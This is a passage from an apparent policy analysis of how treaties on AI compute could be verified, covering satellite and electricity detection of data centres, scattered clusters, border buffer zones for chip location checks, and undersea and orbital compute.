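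Inspectors can also use satellites to search for data centres where there is no paperwork. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data centre of that size usually has an array of cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. But a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

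The main evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. But a classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time, so the true limit may be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

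The limit could also be too optimistic, because some data centres lack the usual cooling equipment. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has the computing power of about 818,000 H100s according to Epoch AI, cools its servers directly with outside air. That site uses more than 1,000 megawatts, so it is too large to overlook. But an operator could use the same design for a 10-megawatt site in a cold climate, and an analyst looking for cooling towers might mistake it for a warehouse.

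Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. A utility can see a 10-megawatt load, but cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants also have loads that a utility can see. At 100 kilowatts, the site is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, which a government hiding a site would refuse, and a site that generates all its own power has no utility account to examine.

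| Method | Smallest site it could find | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | About 10 megawatts (10,000 H100s) | Visible cooling equipment and no attempt to hide |
| Aircraft or drones | Possibly smaller, with no firm figure | Permission to fly over |
| Infrared images | No published figure for land | Heat leaves the site where a sensor can see it |
| Electricity records | About 10 megawatts, with many false leads | A grid connection and a cooperative utility |
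| Permits, suppliers and whistleblowers | No fixed limit, but fewer traces at small sites | Someone keeps records or talks |

The last row is the only one that doesn't depend directly on size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking suppliers of other specialised data-centre components for their sales records, which may include, for example, a dozen large chillers delivered to a textile factory. The paper acknowledges that well-hidden sites with strong security could escape all these methods.

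### Small, scattered and hidden clusters

A state that wanted to train a large model in secret could spread the chips across several smaller data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers splitting 100,000 H100s among 20 networked sites. Each site would hold 5,000 chips and draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes but below the limit for satellite detection. Training across distant sites is slower, but the paper argues that a government determined to break a treaty could easily accept, say, a 30% higher cost.

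Scattering the chips across 20 small sites instead of one big one also creates more chances of discovery, because a state would have to keep 20 groups of builders, neighbours and technicians quiet. If each site had a 10% chance of discovery, independent of the others, investigators would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one. At 5% per site, they would still have a 64% chance. The real probabilities are unknown, and the discoveries probably wouldn't be independent, because one supplier or defector might reveal several sites at once.

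Siting rules with a size limit also need a definition of a site, or a developer could divide a 100-megawatt data centre into ten small ones on the same road. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with the same hardware owner or operator as one data centre, and uses 10 km as a rule of thumb for "nearby". That definition would count the ten buildings as one site but not the 20 linked sites, so a treaty might need to add together sites that share work, as BIS does with linked data centres.

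Counting chips gives an upper limit on hidden compute. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that most of the other 4.5 million are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for ten clusters of 100,000, although many of these chips probably belong to small, ordinary businesses.

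The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, has estimated how much compute China could divert before a future treaty took effect. A comment under its post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the figure as 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes that the diversion began a year before the deal and that American enforcement was competent. It must also assume a much larger world stock by then, since 1.4% of today's 20.2 million chips is fewer than 300,000. It doesn't include the chance that someone would find the chips later, and the project calls its uncertainty substantial.

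*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding data centres. More than 80% of data centre power goes to work other than AI, so searching buildings would mostly turn up ones with no AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip went straight into a monitored facility, investigators would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

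### A buffer around a restricted border

A siting rule could help at borders where signal timing is too coarse to tell which side a chip is on. If the timing check can fail only for chips near a restricted country, a government could require chips to be kept away from the border. The following calculation is original, and no government or research group appears to have proposed such a rule.

Suppose timing shows that a chip is within *R* km of a landmark, and the registered site is *s* km from that landmark. The chip can then be at most *R* + *s* km from the site, even if the owner has moved it in the worst possible direction. If the nearest restricted territory is farther from the site than that, a chip that passes cannot be there. So the buffer *B* has to satisfy

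*B* > *R* + *s*

A reply within 2 ms gives *R* = 300 km at the speed of light in a vacuum, so if the landmark is 20 km from the site, the buffer has to be 320 km wide. Requiring a reply within 1 ms would shrink the buffer to 170 km, and 0.5 ms would shrink it to 95 km. The site could meet the 0.5 ms limit over a good connection, because light in fibre takes only 0.2 ms for the round trip, but this leaves 0.3 ms for all the network equipment and the chip's reply.

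The table applies the three widths to five places. The distances are approximate.

| Place | Nearest restricted territory | 320 km buffer | 170 km buffer | 95 km buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | North Korea, 40 km | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Warsaw | Belarus, 150 km | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Abu Dhabi | Iranian mainland, 240 km | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Busan | North Korea, 350 km | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
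| Johor | None within 900 km | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The widest buffer would also exclude Taipei, Hanoi, Helsinki and Doha. It would cover most of South Korea and Taiwan, including the factories that make many of the chips and their memory. But it would allow Johor, although BIS has singled out Malaysia as a country with a high risk of diversion. Smugglers can also fly chips out, so they don't need to be near a border.

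Banning chips from the buffer zone would burden allies heavily and leave much of the problem unsolved. The buffer makes more sense as a way to decide which check to use. Outside it, a fast reply is enough to show that the chip is not in a restricted country. Inside it, the owner would also have to accept video checks or visits, so a company in Warsaw could still buy chips, provided it let an auditor count them.

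Some of the buffer zone's width is also avoidable. The check measures the chip's distance from the landmark, so the landmark has to be more than 300 km from the border, but the site can be closer. If the landmark is 20 km farther from the border than the site, the site needs to be only about 280 km away. The 320 km figure covers the worst case, in which the landmark is between the site and the border.

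O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location reports could spare third countries from wider export controls, because companies could keep selling there and see where the chips went. Coarse reports would require a wider buffer, which would rule out more sites in those countries. Cutting the limit on reply times from 2 ms to 0.5 ms would take Warsaw and Abu Dhabi out of the buffer, so some governments would have a reason to pay for better landmarks and connections.

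Buffer zones cannot prevent remote use. A Chinese company could rent chips in Busan as easily as in Warsaw, and the chips would pass the timing check in either city.

### Compute at sea

A data centre on the seabed would be hidden from satellites, and a few already exist. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel capsule 36 metres deep off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, but Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs capsules off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100 chips this way.

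By one estimate, such an undersea cluster would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Existing undersea cables can carry the power, and the sea would cool the chips. Repairs are the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging and cleaning a network connector, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. The operator would have to install many spare connections and accept long delays.

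Once the capsules were running, heat would seldom give them away. The warming depends on how much water carries the heat off, and can be estimated as

Δ*T* = *P* / (*c* × *v* × *w* × *h*)

*P* is the power, *c* the heat that a cubic metre of water absorbs per degree, *v* the speed of the current, *w* the width of the cluster and *h* the depth over which the water mixes. A current of 0.17 metres per second keeps the warming to 0.3 °C for a 200-megawatt cluster that is 100 metres wide, if the water mixes over 10 metres. Coastal currents are usually faster than this, and a warming of 0.3 °C is no more than the natural variation in sea temperature. In nearly still water, such as a lake, the warming could reach 2.4 °C.

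Comparing the warming with natural variation is a fair test for a single image. Averaging a year of images might reveal a smaller difference, because the capsules stay in one place and random variation tends to cancel out. But clouds obscure many images, and the satellites that measure sea temperature accurately have coarse resolution.

A floating sensor might hear the 100 or 120 hertz hum of an underwater cluster's transformers from 5 to 20 km away. A country's territorial sea extends 22 km from its coast, so foreign investigators would generally need to put the sensor inside it, with permission or in secret. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so somebody would still have to send an underwater vehicle to identify the source.

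Investigators have a better chance of finding an undersea data centre while it is being built. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has stopped broadcasting. Few shipyards can build the capsules that hold the chips. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could hide chips much more easily underground or in an ordinary industrial building, where lorries and technicians attract little attention.

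A cable connects each of these capsules to the country that supplies its power, and inside the territorial sea that country's law applies as it does on land. A ship on the high seas, however, is generally subject only to the law of the country where it is registered, so an operator could choose a country with few rules. The buffer would not help either, because a ship sailing at 20 knots covers 320 km in under nine hours. Its chips could pass a daily timing check every morning and spend each night somewhere else.

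### Compute in orbit

The Spectator presents freedom from city councils as one of the great advantages of putting data centres in space. Several companies are working on it. Google plans to launch two test satellites in 2027 with four AI chips each, according to Semafor's *Google wants to build solar-powered data centers in space*. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* predicts that orbital data centres will provide no meaningful share of the world's compute before 2030, assuming that AI does not transform the economy first. Launching a kilogram now costs about $1,500, and solar power in orbit would become cheaper than any source on Earth if that fell to around $50. Slow links between satellites would probably limit orbital data centres to running models instead of training them, at least early on.

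A siting rule based on distance from a border makes no sense for a satellite in low orbit, which circles the Earth about every 95 minutes and passes over many countries a day. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registered the satellite keeps jurisdiction over it wherever it flies, so an American satellite is under American law even when it is above Shanghai.

Hardware in orbit is easier to find than hardware on Earth. Radars track satellites continuously, a landmark could time a chip as it passed overhead, and a smuggler could hardly ship it to Shenzhen. It is harder to establish who controls it. American export regulations have long excluded the launch of an item into space from their definition of an export, but they count it as an export if someone in the United States transfers the registration, control or ownership of a satellite to a person from an arms-embargoed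 country. An official could check the registration in a public record but would need company records to check the ownership.

Renting out the satellite's computing power would change neither of them. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers foreign data centres, and lawyers could argue over whether a satellite registered in the United States counts as foreign. If it doesn't, a Chinese company could rent any number of chips in orbit without its supplier needing a licence under that rule, as it can with chips in Virginia.
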